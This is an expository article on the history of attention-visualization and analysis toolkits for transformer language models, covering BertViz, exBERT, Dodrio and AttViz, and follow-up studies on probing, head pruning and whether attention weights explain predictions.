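# Visualization and analysis toolkits for transformer language models, from BertViz to TransformerLens and HeadVis

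## What a transformer computes, and the tools that existed before 2019

Toolkits for visualizing and analyzing transformer language models are programs that display the numbers a model computes between its input text and its output. Some also let the user change those numbers and see how the output changes. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, wrote most of them for their own use and published them as open-source software.

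Language models need such tools because nobody decides what any one parameter is for. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the model predicts text well. Many older NLP systems used features that people had designed, such as parts of speech or word classes, so a developer could at least look up which features mattered. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), a survey of the field just before these tools multiplied, describes much of the work as an attempt to find those same categories inside networks that learn directly from text.

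### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was developed at Google for machine translation. Later language models kept its basic parts.

A language model completing "The dogs near the gate" should choose "bark" over "barks" because the subject is "dogs", three places before the last word. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The original English–German transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which in that model was a list of 512 numbers learned in training. Since a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, the model adds a second vector that depends only on position.

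The vectors, one per position, then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward block expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers now call the running sum at each position the residual stream. The original design also rescales the sum after every addition.

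An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight in the original model. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, of 64 numbers each. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at this position. The key encodes what a position offers for matching against queries, and the value holds the content that the head will pass along if the match is good. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

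Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, which yields positive weights that sum to 1. These are the attention weights, and the head's output at a position is the average of all the values under those weights.

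Suppose the query at "gate" has a product of 24 with the key of "dogs", 8 with its own key and 0 with the other three. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 3, 1 and 0. After the softmax, "dogs" has a weight of about 0.78, "gate" about 0.11, and the remaining words about 0.04 each. The head's output at "gate" is then mostly the value from "dogs", which may well carry the information that the subject is plural. Without the division, the scores would be 24, 8 and 0, and "dogs" would get almost all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling for roughly this reason. Products of long vectors tend to be large, and a saturated softmax has very small gradients, which leave training with almost no signal.

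After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "gate" into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A well-trained model gives "bark" a higher probability than "barks".

An attention weight indicates where a head's output came from. A picture of the weights doesn't show what information the value vector contained or whether any later layer used it.

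### BERT and GPT-2

The translation model had two stacks of layers, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. The two models mainly studied with the 2019 tools each use only one of these stacks.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the encoder. Its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token. It replaces the rest with random tokens or leaves them unchanged, because the mask token never appears when people later use the model. BERT is also trained to predict whether the second sentence in a pair really followed the first, so every input has a marker at the start and a separator between the sentences. Both markers take part in attention like any other token, so they appear with the words in pictures of BERT's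 attention. The smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the larger has 24 layers of 16 heads.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses the decoder and predicts the next token, as in the example with the dogs. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. On a grid of attention weights, GPT-2's nonzero weights therefore fill only a triangle, while BERT's can fill the whole square.

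### Reading internal values and changing them

An *activation* is any number or vector that a model computes while processing an input, such as a query, an attention weight or the residual stream after the third layer. Activations vary with the input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. A *gradient* measures how fast one number, such as the logit for "bark", would rise or fall with a very small change in another, such as one entry in the embedding of "dogs".

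A *hook* is a function that a programmer attaches to a point in the model. Whenever the computation reaches that point, the hook receives the current activation and can store it or hand back a replacement. Replacement is what makes experiments possible. In an *ablation* the experimenter removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much the predictions suffer. (Activation patching, the staple of later libraries, puts in an activation from a run on a different input.)

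A *probing classifier* tests what information a model's activations contain, without changing them. The researcher freezes a trained model, runs it on text with linguistic labels, records the activations and trains a small second model to predict the labels from them. If the small model can tell nouns from verbs, the activations contain that distinction, but the large model may not use it. Vanmassenhove and colleagues, cited by Belinkov and Glass, found a gap of this kind in a translation system. A probe recovered the tense from the encoded sentence about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations. Giulianelli and colleagues had done this by 2018 with a recurrent network. They adjusted its hidden activations according to the error of a probe for singular and plural, and its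 predictions of agreement improved. They did not report how the change affected the rest of the network's performance.

### What the 2019 generation inherited

Pictures of attention predate the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. Earlier networks of this type had to encode the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector. With attention, the decoder could compute a new weighted average over all the source words for each word it produced.

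The weights were easy to show as a heatmap, with the English words along one side of a grid, the French words along the other, and each cell shaded from black (0) to white (1). Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. The bright cells left the diagonal at "European Economic Area", which French reverses to "zone économique européenne", so "zone" matched "Area", "économique" matched "Economic", and "européenne" matched "European". The heatmap was a printed figure that readers could not interact with.

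The attention heatmap was also easy to over-interpret. Luong, Pham and Manning's *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) set similar heatmaps beside reference alignments and showed less sharp patterns, with one variant tending to return to the start of the source sentence. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights more directly with the output of a conventional word-alignment program. The weights looked like a word-by-word dictionary of the translation, but they sometimes paired words in ways that matched neither the program's output nor what a human reader would expect.

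Interactive tools began with the hidden states of recurrent networks. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, which drew each entry of the hidden vector as a line running over the words of a text. They had first tried a heatmap but dropped it, partly because it emphasized which entries were adjacent, although their order is arbitrary. The user selected a phrase, such as "a little prince", and set a threshold, and LSTMVis found the entries that stayed above it throughout the phrase. The user could also require those entries to be below the threshold just before or just after the phrase. A second panel listed the 50 passages in a large corpus with the most similar set of active entries, which the user could colour by part of speech or any other annotation. These controls changed the search but did not modify the network.

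In a model trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues held that the tool could suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it, so they tested this one separately by statistically projecting the patterns for all the labelled phrases in a standard dataset. Noun and verb phrases did separate. They also published usage figures, which few makers of such tools do. The website drew about 5,600 visitors in its first week. Over time, only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the explanatory video.

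Two years later, much of the same group built *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a tool for inspecting and altering a translation model's computation. It divided translation into five stages: encoding the source, decoding, attention between the two, prediction of the next word, and beam search, which tracks several candidate translations and picks the best. It displayed the attention links, the most likely next words at each step, and the tree of candidates. For any internal vector, it could also show the most similar vectors from 50,000 training sentences. Users could swap a source word for a near neighbour, edit the source or target sentence, force a particular next word, or overwrite the attention weights, and see the resulting translation.

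The main example is a German sentence about long journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model's translation left out "dark". An analyst looks at the encoder's vector for "dunkel" and finds that its neighbours in the training data are mostly other uses of the same word, so the encoder seems sound. The decoder's neighbours also look right, and the attention link to "dunkel" is strong. At the prediction stage, "to" scores slightly higher than "dark", and the search tree shows that the beam search never followed "dark". When the analyst clicks on "dark" to force it, the correct translation appears. This is stronger evidence than the earlier checks, which rely on judging whether neighbours and links look plausible, because it tests the diagnosis by changing the word choice. But it repairs only one sentence, and showing that the narrow beam was a general fault would take a wider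 search over many sentences.

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, published a viewer for the architecture in 2017 as part of Tensor2Tensor, Google's library for training such models. Vaswani and colleagues credit him with the project's visualizations. The viewer drew lines from each token to the tokens it attended to, gave each head a colour, and overlaid the heads of one layer. Users could choose what to display but could not alter the computation. The appendix of the transformer paper shows pictures in this style. In one, several heads in the fifth layer link "making" to the distant words "more difficult". In another, two heads form sharp links from "its" to earlier words, apparently the ones the pronoun refers to. Vaswani and colleagues concluded that the heads had clearly learned different tasks, though the examples they printed cover only a few sentences and a single layer.

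Belinkov and Glass reviewed the tools available at the end of 2018 and noted that evaluations of visualizations seldom went beyond showing examples. They left open how useful the visualizations would be.

### Why tools multiplied in 2019

Until then, toolmakers had to find a way to get a model's internal values before they could visualize them. LSTMVis required users to export hidden states from their own models into files of a set format. For Seq2Seq-Vis, Strobelt and colleagues had to extend the code of OpenNMT, a translation toolkit, to read its internal vectors and write new attention weights into it, an approach that limited a tool to people who used the same software.

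BERT beat earlier systems on eleven language tasks, and Devlin and colleagues released the trained models along with the code, so thousands of people were soon using the same network and had the same reasons to inspect it. The company Hugging Face then made such models much easier to use. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes its library, which puts BERT, GPT-2 and many other models behind one interface and keeps the code close to each original so that users can examine its parts. Two lines of code load a trained model, and a single setting makes it return the attention weights of every layer and head along with its ordinary output. By mid-2020 the library's public hub held 2,097 models from its users, and a model's page could link directly to the new viewer exBERT. In *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) credit open repositories of this kind with making rapid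 experiments possible.

Researchers also had places to publish their tools. The BlackboxNLP workshop, on analyzing and interpreting neural networks for language, was held at two of the field's main conferences, EMNLP in 2018 and ACL in 2019. Conferences also had demonstration tracks for short papers about working software, so researchers could publish a visualization tool in its own right. EMNLP's track included attention viewers in 2017 and 2018, among them one by Lee, Shin and Kim that let users manipulate the attention of a translation model. These tracks came before the surge in tools, so they probably explain why people wrote papers about their tools, but the shared models better explain why so many tools appeared at once.

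A single heatmap was enough for a translation network with one set of attention weights, but not for the larger BERT model, which produces 384 sets (24 layers × 16 heads) for every input, as Jesse Vig points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019). To display them, Vig adapted Jones's viewer to BERT and GPT-2 in a tool called BertViz.

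## Attention viewers, 2019–2021

BertViz runs inside a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. The user loads a model from the Hugging Face library, gives it a sentence and passes the resulting attention weights to BertViz, which draws them. The *BertViz* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to December 2018. Vig had to adapt Jones's viewer because it was designed for translation models with both an encoder and a decoder. He also added two displays, one for the whole model and one for the arithmetic inside a single head.

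### The three views of BertViz

The attention-head view keeps Jones's coloured lines, which connect each token in a left-hand copy of the input to the tokens it attends to in a right-hand copy. Heavier lines mean larger attention weights. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only the lines from that token. When the input to BERT is a pair of sentences, the user can filter the view to show only attention from the first sentence to the second, or the reverse.

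Some heads have patterns that are easy to see. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* shows GPT-2's attention on the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". In one head, every word attends to the word before it, and in another, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier words except the first. Other GPT-2 heads focus on list items, verbs or acronyms. Vig reports that these heads behaved similarly on other inputs but gives no counts.

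The model view is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell is a thumbnail of that head's lines, and BERT-Large has 384 of them. The thumbnails are too small to show text, so the user picks one by the shape of its lines and clicks to enlarge it and see the tokens.

In an earlier preprint of the paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) noticed a pattern that is easy to see in the grid: many GPT-2 heads had the same shape, with all the lines running to the first token. He took this for a null pattern, which a head produces when the text contains nothing of the kind it responds to, because its weights must still sum to 1. If he was right, a heavy line to the first token often has little to do with that token. He suggested giving the model a dedicated position for this attention, mainly to make the visualizations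 easier to read, and said it was unclear whether the change would improve performance.

The neuron view shows how a head computes its attention weights. A "neuron" here is one entry of a query or key vector. The user selects a token, and BertViz shows the calculation from left to right: the token's query, the key of every token it could attend to, the entry-by-entry products of the query and each key, the sum of those products, and the weight after the softmax.

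This example uses vectors with two entries to keep the steps easy to follow, while attention heads in BERT-base and the small GPT-2 use vectors with 64. The selected token has the query (1, 2), and three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Key | Products, entry by entry | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
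| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.58 |

The exponentials of the scaled scores are about 2.03, 4.11 and 8.34, and dividing each by their total of 14.48 gives the last column. The attention-head view would show only these three weights, while the products also show that the second entry contributed two of the three points in the highest score. BertViz colours positive numbers blue and negative ones orange, with stronger colour for larger values, so an entry that matters for many tokens appears as a stripe down the column.

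Vig (2019) used this view in *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* to examine how three heads of BERT-base produce their patterns. One head, in layer 7, sends most of its attention to the separator between sentences. The separator's key has a few large entries and many close to zero, and the other tokens' queries match it at the large entries. Another head, in layer 0, spreads its attention evenly over the words of the same sentence. Two to four entries largely determine this pattern. At those entries, the query and key have the same sign if the tokens are in the same sentence and opposite signs otherwise. This first layer can distinguish the sentences because BERT adds a vector to each input embedding that marks which of the two sentences the token belongs to.

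The third head, in layer 2, attends to the next word. Many entries contribute, and different ones matter at different positions. Vig reasons that a few entries are enough to mark a separator or a sentence, but a next-word head needs more because it has to match each query with one key out of as many as 512 positions. The position vectors that BERT adds at the input can supply the information to tell these positions apart. This explanation fits the pictures, but he didn't change any of the entries to see whether the patterns would break.

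The neuron view also takes more work to support than the other two because the Hugging Face library returns attention weights but not queries and keys. Vig had to modify the code of each model to get them. According to the *BertViz* documentation, the neuron view in release 1.4.1 still works only with the bundled versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), while the other views work with most Hugging Face models. Long inputs and large models also slow the tool down, according to the same documentation.

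### Vig's use cases

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* offers one use case for each view. The best known concerns gender bias. Vig prompted the small GPT-2 with "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and generated the most probable word at each step. After "She", the model continued with "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about'", which suggests that the nurse is speaking. After "He", it continued with "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", so "He" is presumably the doctor. Vig found a head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to, in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor".

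The picture fits the two continuations well, which is probably why it is persuasive. But it comes from one head and two prompts, and neither prompt tests whether the continuation depends on the head. Vig had written in the preprint that the result suggested the model was "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". The later paper leaves that sentence out and claims only that the tool could inform work on detecting and controlling bias. (A later causal experiment on gender bias did change the model's internal values.)

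For the model view, paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) replaced the preprint's example of idle heads. A head that connects words across the two sentences has a cross-hatched thumbnail, so a user can find it quickly in the grid. Vig points to head 0 in layer 3 of BERT-base, given the sentences "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". The example uses BERT without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that a model trained to judge paraphrases would use this head, though the head may well be relevant to paraphrase.

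The neuron view's example is a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. Its queries are almost the same for every token except the first, so the pattern seems to depend very little on what the words are. At a few entries of the query and key vectors, the product of the two shrinks as the other token gets further away. Vig proposed adjusting these entries to control how fast the attention fades, with a slower decline for scientific prose than for a children's story. BertViz could not make such adjustments, and Vig did not test the idea another way.

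All three cases are based on a few sentences that Vig chose. They demonstrate well what a user can notice, and he presented them as examples of use rather than as measurements. The current *BertViz* documentation adds a warning that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions, a point that researchers were already disputing in 2019.

### exBERT and the search for similar contexts

A line between two words doesn't show what information the head is moving. To help identify it, exBERT compares a token's internal vector with those of thousands of tokens whose grammar is already known. Strobelt and Gehrmann had used a similar search in LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, and with Hoover they extended it to the heads of a transformer.

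Before the user types anything, a program splits a corpus into sentences and labels each token with its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words and, if it is part of a name, the type of name. The model then processes the corpus, and exBERT stores each token's vector at every layer. When the user selects a token in a new sentence, exBERT finds the 50 stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their lengths. The user sees the 50 matching tokens in their original sentences, with histograms of their grammatical labels. Another histogram counts the labels of the token to which each match attends most.

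The user can also search by head. exBERT scales the output of each head in a layer to length 1 and joins the outputs into one long vector. To search by only some heads, it sets the other heads' values to zero in the query vector. The scaling gives each chosen head equal weight, so the ranking depends on the average cosine similarity over those heads.

Hoover and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2019 preprint with BERT-base, using *The Wizard of Oz* as the corpus and a sentence about a girl who goes to a pub "to escape the din of her city" as the input. They replaced "escape" with the mask token, whose input embedding carries no information about the missing word. If the vector at that position later resembles the vectors of verbs, the information that a verb belongs there must have come from the rest of the sentence.

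At layer 1 the nearest matches are mostly punctuation and determiners such as "the", the most common tokens in English, and the masked position attends mainly to itself. By layer 5 some of the matches are verbs, and at layer 6 most are. In later layers the matches are still mostly verbs, with some prepositions. At the last layer they are verbs again, and BERT's predictions for the masked word include "pass", "see", "hear" and "breathe".

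A search by head gives a clear result at an earlier layer. At layer 5, where the token's own vector is still ambiguous, a search with all 12 heads returns mainly verbs. One plausible reason is that the heads' outputs contain only what that layer has gathered from the sentence, while the token's vector also includes everything from earlier layers. In 18 of the 50 matches, the heads had picked out the verb's direct object, which in the example sentence is "din".

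Hoover and colleagues then tried to find out which heads were responsible. No single head picked out direct objects. When they searched with the six heads that attended most to "din", the results were mostly objects of prepositions. Heads 6 and 9 together found direct objects, along with some determiners. They concluded that the relation depends on a combination of heads. That may be true, but their method makes such a combination easy to find. Twelve heads allow 4,095 selections, and someone who tries enough of them on one sentence will probably find a pair that looks meaningful.

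Another example in the preprint is head 0 of layer 2, which attends to the next word. For a search from "of", the strongest attention went to the following word in all 50 matches, so the head does seem to work by position. Most of the matches were prepositions, and the word after them was often a possessive such as "her" or "its". Hoover and colleagues inferred that the head had also learned to attend to possessives after prepositions. A simpler explanation is that the search itself favored possessives. In the example sentence the word after "of" is "her", so the head's output at "of" consists mostly of the value vector from "her". A search for similar outputs would then tend to return places where the next word is also a possessive, even if the head attends to the next word whatever it is. A search from an "of" before an ordinary noun could help distinguish the two explanations.

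### What changed in the 2020 version

The version that Hoover and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2020 repeats the "escape" example, reporting that the masked word has no connection with verbs at layer 6 and a firm one by layer 9. These results appear to differ from the preprint's, but much of the difference is probably due to numbering. The preprint counts layers and heads from 0, whereas the 2020 paper refers to a head "5-12" in a model with 12 heads per layer, so it must count from 1. Its layer 6 would be the preprint's layer 5, where the preprint also found only a few verbs. Comparing heads between the two papers requires the same correction.

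The 2020 paper puts more weight on reproducing known results. Kevin Clark and colleagues had already studied extensively which BERT heads correspond to which grammatical relations, and Hoover and colleagues showed that a few clicks in exBERT could lead to some of the same patterns. One head links prepositions to their objects, and a search from "in" through part of Wikipedia found many more sentences with the pattern. Another head links "she" and "her" to "Kim", but Hoover and colleagues couldn't check this pattern in the same way because the corpus didn't label which person each pronoun refers to.

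exBERT also supports GPT-2. Since GPT-2 predicts the next token, exBERT's histograms count the labels of the word after each match instead of those of the match itself. Heads in several layers appeared to detect the "to" that comes before a verb. Those in the earlier layers also responded to "to" as a preposition, so they may only be matching the word.

The most interesting addition is another test of gender bias, which is useful to compare with Vig's. Hoover and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "The man visited the nurse and told", and it assigned a probability of 90% to "her" as the next word and 6% to "him". When they replaced "nurse" with "doctor", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. This test measures the prediction directly and shows that one noun changed it, at least in this sentence. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked much the same for both versions,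 so someone who saw only those patterns would have missed the bias. The two versions could still differ in their value vectors, even where the attention weights match, or in the attention in earlier layers.

exBERT displays a small number of neighbours for one token at a time, and Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that these may not represent what a head does in general. They recommend using the tool to refine a hypothesis and testing it afterwards with statistics on a larger scale. There were practical obstacles too. The notes that Hoover and colleagues published with the code restrict exBERT to English and to one sequence at a time, so it can't show attention between a pair of sentences as BertViz can. The stored vectors for a corpus may take up many gigabytes, and searching by head requires changes to the model's code. The version on Hugging Face's model pages left out the corpus search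 altogether. People who opened exBERT from one of those pages got an attention viewer without the feature that set it apart.

### Dodrio and AttViz

By 2021, BertViz could already show every head at once, but users had to choose among them by the look of their thumbnails. *Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) added measurements to help with the choice. Its overview colours each head by how well its attention matches relations of grammar or meaning, and makes the more important heads larger. After picking a head, the user can compare its attention with arcs that show the sentence's grammatical structure, and see where the two differ. In one example, attention links "it" to "film", the word the pronoun stands for. Wang, Turko and Chau had not yet run a user study, so it was uncertain how much *Dodrio* helped in practice.

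Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020) built *AttViz*, a website for models that sort texts into categories. Unlike viewers that draw links between words, it shows only how much each token attends to itself, which is the diagonal of the attention grid. They call this "self-attention", although the term normally covers all attention among the tokens of one text. Because each head has a single number per token, AttViz can print the values of many heads in rows beneath the text, with the category probabilities above it.

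AttViz also calculates the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy of each token's values across heads. If one head of 12 has a value of 0.9 and the rest are at zero, the maximum is 0.9 but the mean is only 0.075. This difference matters because Škrlj and colleagues found that only a few heads had high values for any given token. They suggested that the other heads might deal with relations between tokens, which AttViz doesn't show.

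Škrlj and colleagues tried AttViz on a BERT model that they had trained to sort BBC news articles into five topics, with 96% accuracy. In a segment that the model correctly labelled as business, "trillion", "uk" and "total" had high attention values. In a politics segment, one head emphasized "servants", from "civil servants". These words make sense for their topics, but the researchers did not remove them to see whether the label would change. They also noticed that the first token had a high value in most documents. They suggested that pretraining had taught the model to predict the next token, but BERT is not trained that way. They also suggested that the first word may carry much of a sentence's meaning. This is possible, but idle attention of the kind Vig had described in GPT-2 might also explain the high values.

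### What BertViz left out

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* ends with features Vig still wanted to build, including a single interface for moving between the three views and a display of value vectors and other activations. In the worked example above, the third token has a weight of 0.58. If its value vector were close to zero, the head would take almost nothing from that token, but BertViz would still draw the same heavy line. exBERT partly filled this gap, since its search compares the vectors that result from attention.

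Vig's last item was a way to change the model, either by overwriting attention weights or by editing individual neurons. Seq2Seq-Vis had let users overwrite the attention of a translation model in 2018. exBERT let them mask a word and watch the attention shift, but masking changes the model's internal values only indirectly, through the input. Vig's preprint, but not the later paper, also proposed measuring how much attention affects a model's predictions across a range of tasks.

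## What attention pictures led researchers to ask

Within months of Vig's first BertViz examples, other researchers were measuring the same kinds of patterns across whole corpora. They then asked whether the heads affected the output, and whether attention weights could explain predictions.

### What does this head look at?

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and averaged the attention of all 144 heads. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. In layers 6 to 10, the separator between sentences received over half of all attention, although a token that occurs twice in 128 would get about 1/64 if heads spread their attention evenly.

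Clark and colleagues thought a head was more likely to attend to the separator because its function didn't apply than because the separator collected information about the whole passage for later heads to read. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the separators were collecting information, their attention should range widely over the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the separators themselves. Clark and colleagues also computed how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the response was tiny for weights on the separator. This fits Vig's guess about the GPT-2 heads that attend to the first token, and it is better evidence than the shape of the lines in an attention picture.

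For grammar, they used dependency relations, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", "cat" depends on "chased" as its direct object. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from a given head as that head's prediction. They scored the predictions against annotated *Wall Street Journal* text. Because many related words are close together, they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

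| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads for each row must raise the scores a little, but it can't account for gaps of 40 points. Pictures of heads can still mislead. In the row for nouns that modify other nouns, a rule that ignores the words does as well as the best head, even though a picture of that head would look just as grammatical as one of the direct-object head.

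No single head covered grammar as a whole. When Clark and colleagues trained a probing classifier on the attention weights of all the heads and ordinary word embeddings, it linked 77% of words correctly. A classifier that used the embeddings and the distances between words, but no attention weights, linked 58% correctly. One that used attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights linked only 30% correctly, so most of the grammatical information came from training. One head also linked pronouns and noun phrases to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65% accuracy, compared with 52% for matching the main word and 69% for a small rule-based system.

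Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did similar work on the small GPT-2 and supplemented BertViz's pictures with statistics from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They measured the idle pattern and found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. They excluded this attention from the rest of the analysis.

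They then measured what share of a head's remaining attention fell on pairs of tokens in a dependency relation. The best head, in layer 4, scored 0.42. But in BertViz, its lines run from each token to the one before. Two neighbouring tokens in this corpus have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, so a head that always attended to the previous token would get the same score. On a second measure, of how much a head's pattern varies between inputs, the layer 4 head scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of any head. This confirmed the BertViz picture, which was more informative here than the syntax score.

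Vig and Belinkov also improved on trying sentences by hand. For each head, they ranked 100,000 sentences by the largest single attention weight in each. One head in layer 10 linked an unfinished acronym to the part of the full name that supplies its next letters, as from "AM" to "Safety" in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)". Another, in layer 11, linked the comma after a town to the town's name, presumably because the state or country comes next. The top-ranked sentences show a head's most distinctive behavior, but Vig and Belinkov noted that most heads responded to several kinds of pattern.

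These measurements describe attention but don't show that the model depends on it. Clark and colleagues accepted this limit, since they wanted to know what BERT had learned about language. They counted a head that tracks a grammatical relation as a finding even if BERT doesn't always use that head on a particular task.

### Does the head matter?

The direct way to find out is to remove heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoders had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They first traced each output score backwards through the network to estimate how much every head had contributed. Among the heads that contributed most, they identified three roles:

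- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head follows a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed distance.
- A rare-word head, of which each model had one in its first layer, tends to point to the least frequent word in the sentence.

To prune the encoder, they multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. Because that number has no useful gradient, they made each gate random during training, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalized the probabilities of being open. Nearly all the gates ended up either open or shut. In the English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, by 0.15. With film subtitles,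 which are shorter and simpler, a model with four heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

The positional and syntactic heads lasted longest. (A recent overview, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), reports that positional heads were among the least important, the reverse of what Voita and colleagues found.) With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads in every role. With fewer, some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so the encoder was adapting as it lost heads. The experiment therefore shows that a retrained encoder can manage with ten heads, but not that the other 38 did nothing in the original.

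Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a larger translation model without retraining it. They set the output of each of its 96 encoder heads to zero, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. Many layers worked adequately with a single head. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by more than 13 points, from about 36.

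Removing many heads at once did more damage. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly the loss responded to a small change in each head's output, then removed them starting with the lowest-ranked. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with no noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. One would expect this difference from the single removals if heads duplicate each other's work. Kadem and Zheng explain that when two components do the same job, removing either has little effect, so both look unimportant until both are removed.

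Later theory helps explain why some heads are specialized and others dispensable. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats attention as a store of relations between items. Splitting the key vectors among several heads reduces interference between relations, but heads that are too small can't represent a relation properly. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which only one token in the input is relevant. Roughly one head per hidden feature is enough there, so a model with H heads and F features can lose about H − F of them. Heads with nothing relevant to attend to put their weight on irrelevant tokens, and a modified softmax reduces this noise by letting a head's weights sum to less than 1. Vig proposed a different remedy for the same problem, a dedicated position for idle attention.

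The pruning results mean that a head can have a clear pattern in a viewer without being important to the model. BertViz shows all 144 heads as thumbnails of the same size, including those the model can lose without any measurable change.

### Do the weights explain the prediction?

Even if a head matters in general, its weights on a particular input may be a poor guide to which words decided the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

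In the first test, they compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in output when they deleted it. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the values were close to 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

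Jain and Wallace next shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and measured how much the output changed. Often it hardly changed, even when one word had started with most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste", which seems a sensible reason for its verdict. The search found weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction the same. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few words carried the evidence in records that indicated diabetes, and changing the weights changed the answer.

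Their likely explanation is that a recurrent network mixes the words before attention sees them. The hidden state at "was" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone. When they ran a simpler model without this mixing, τ with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDb.

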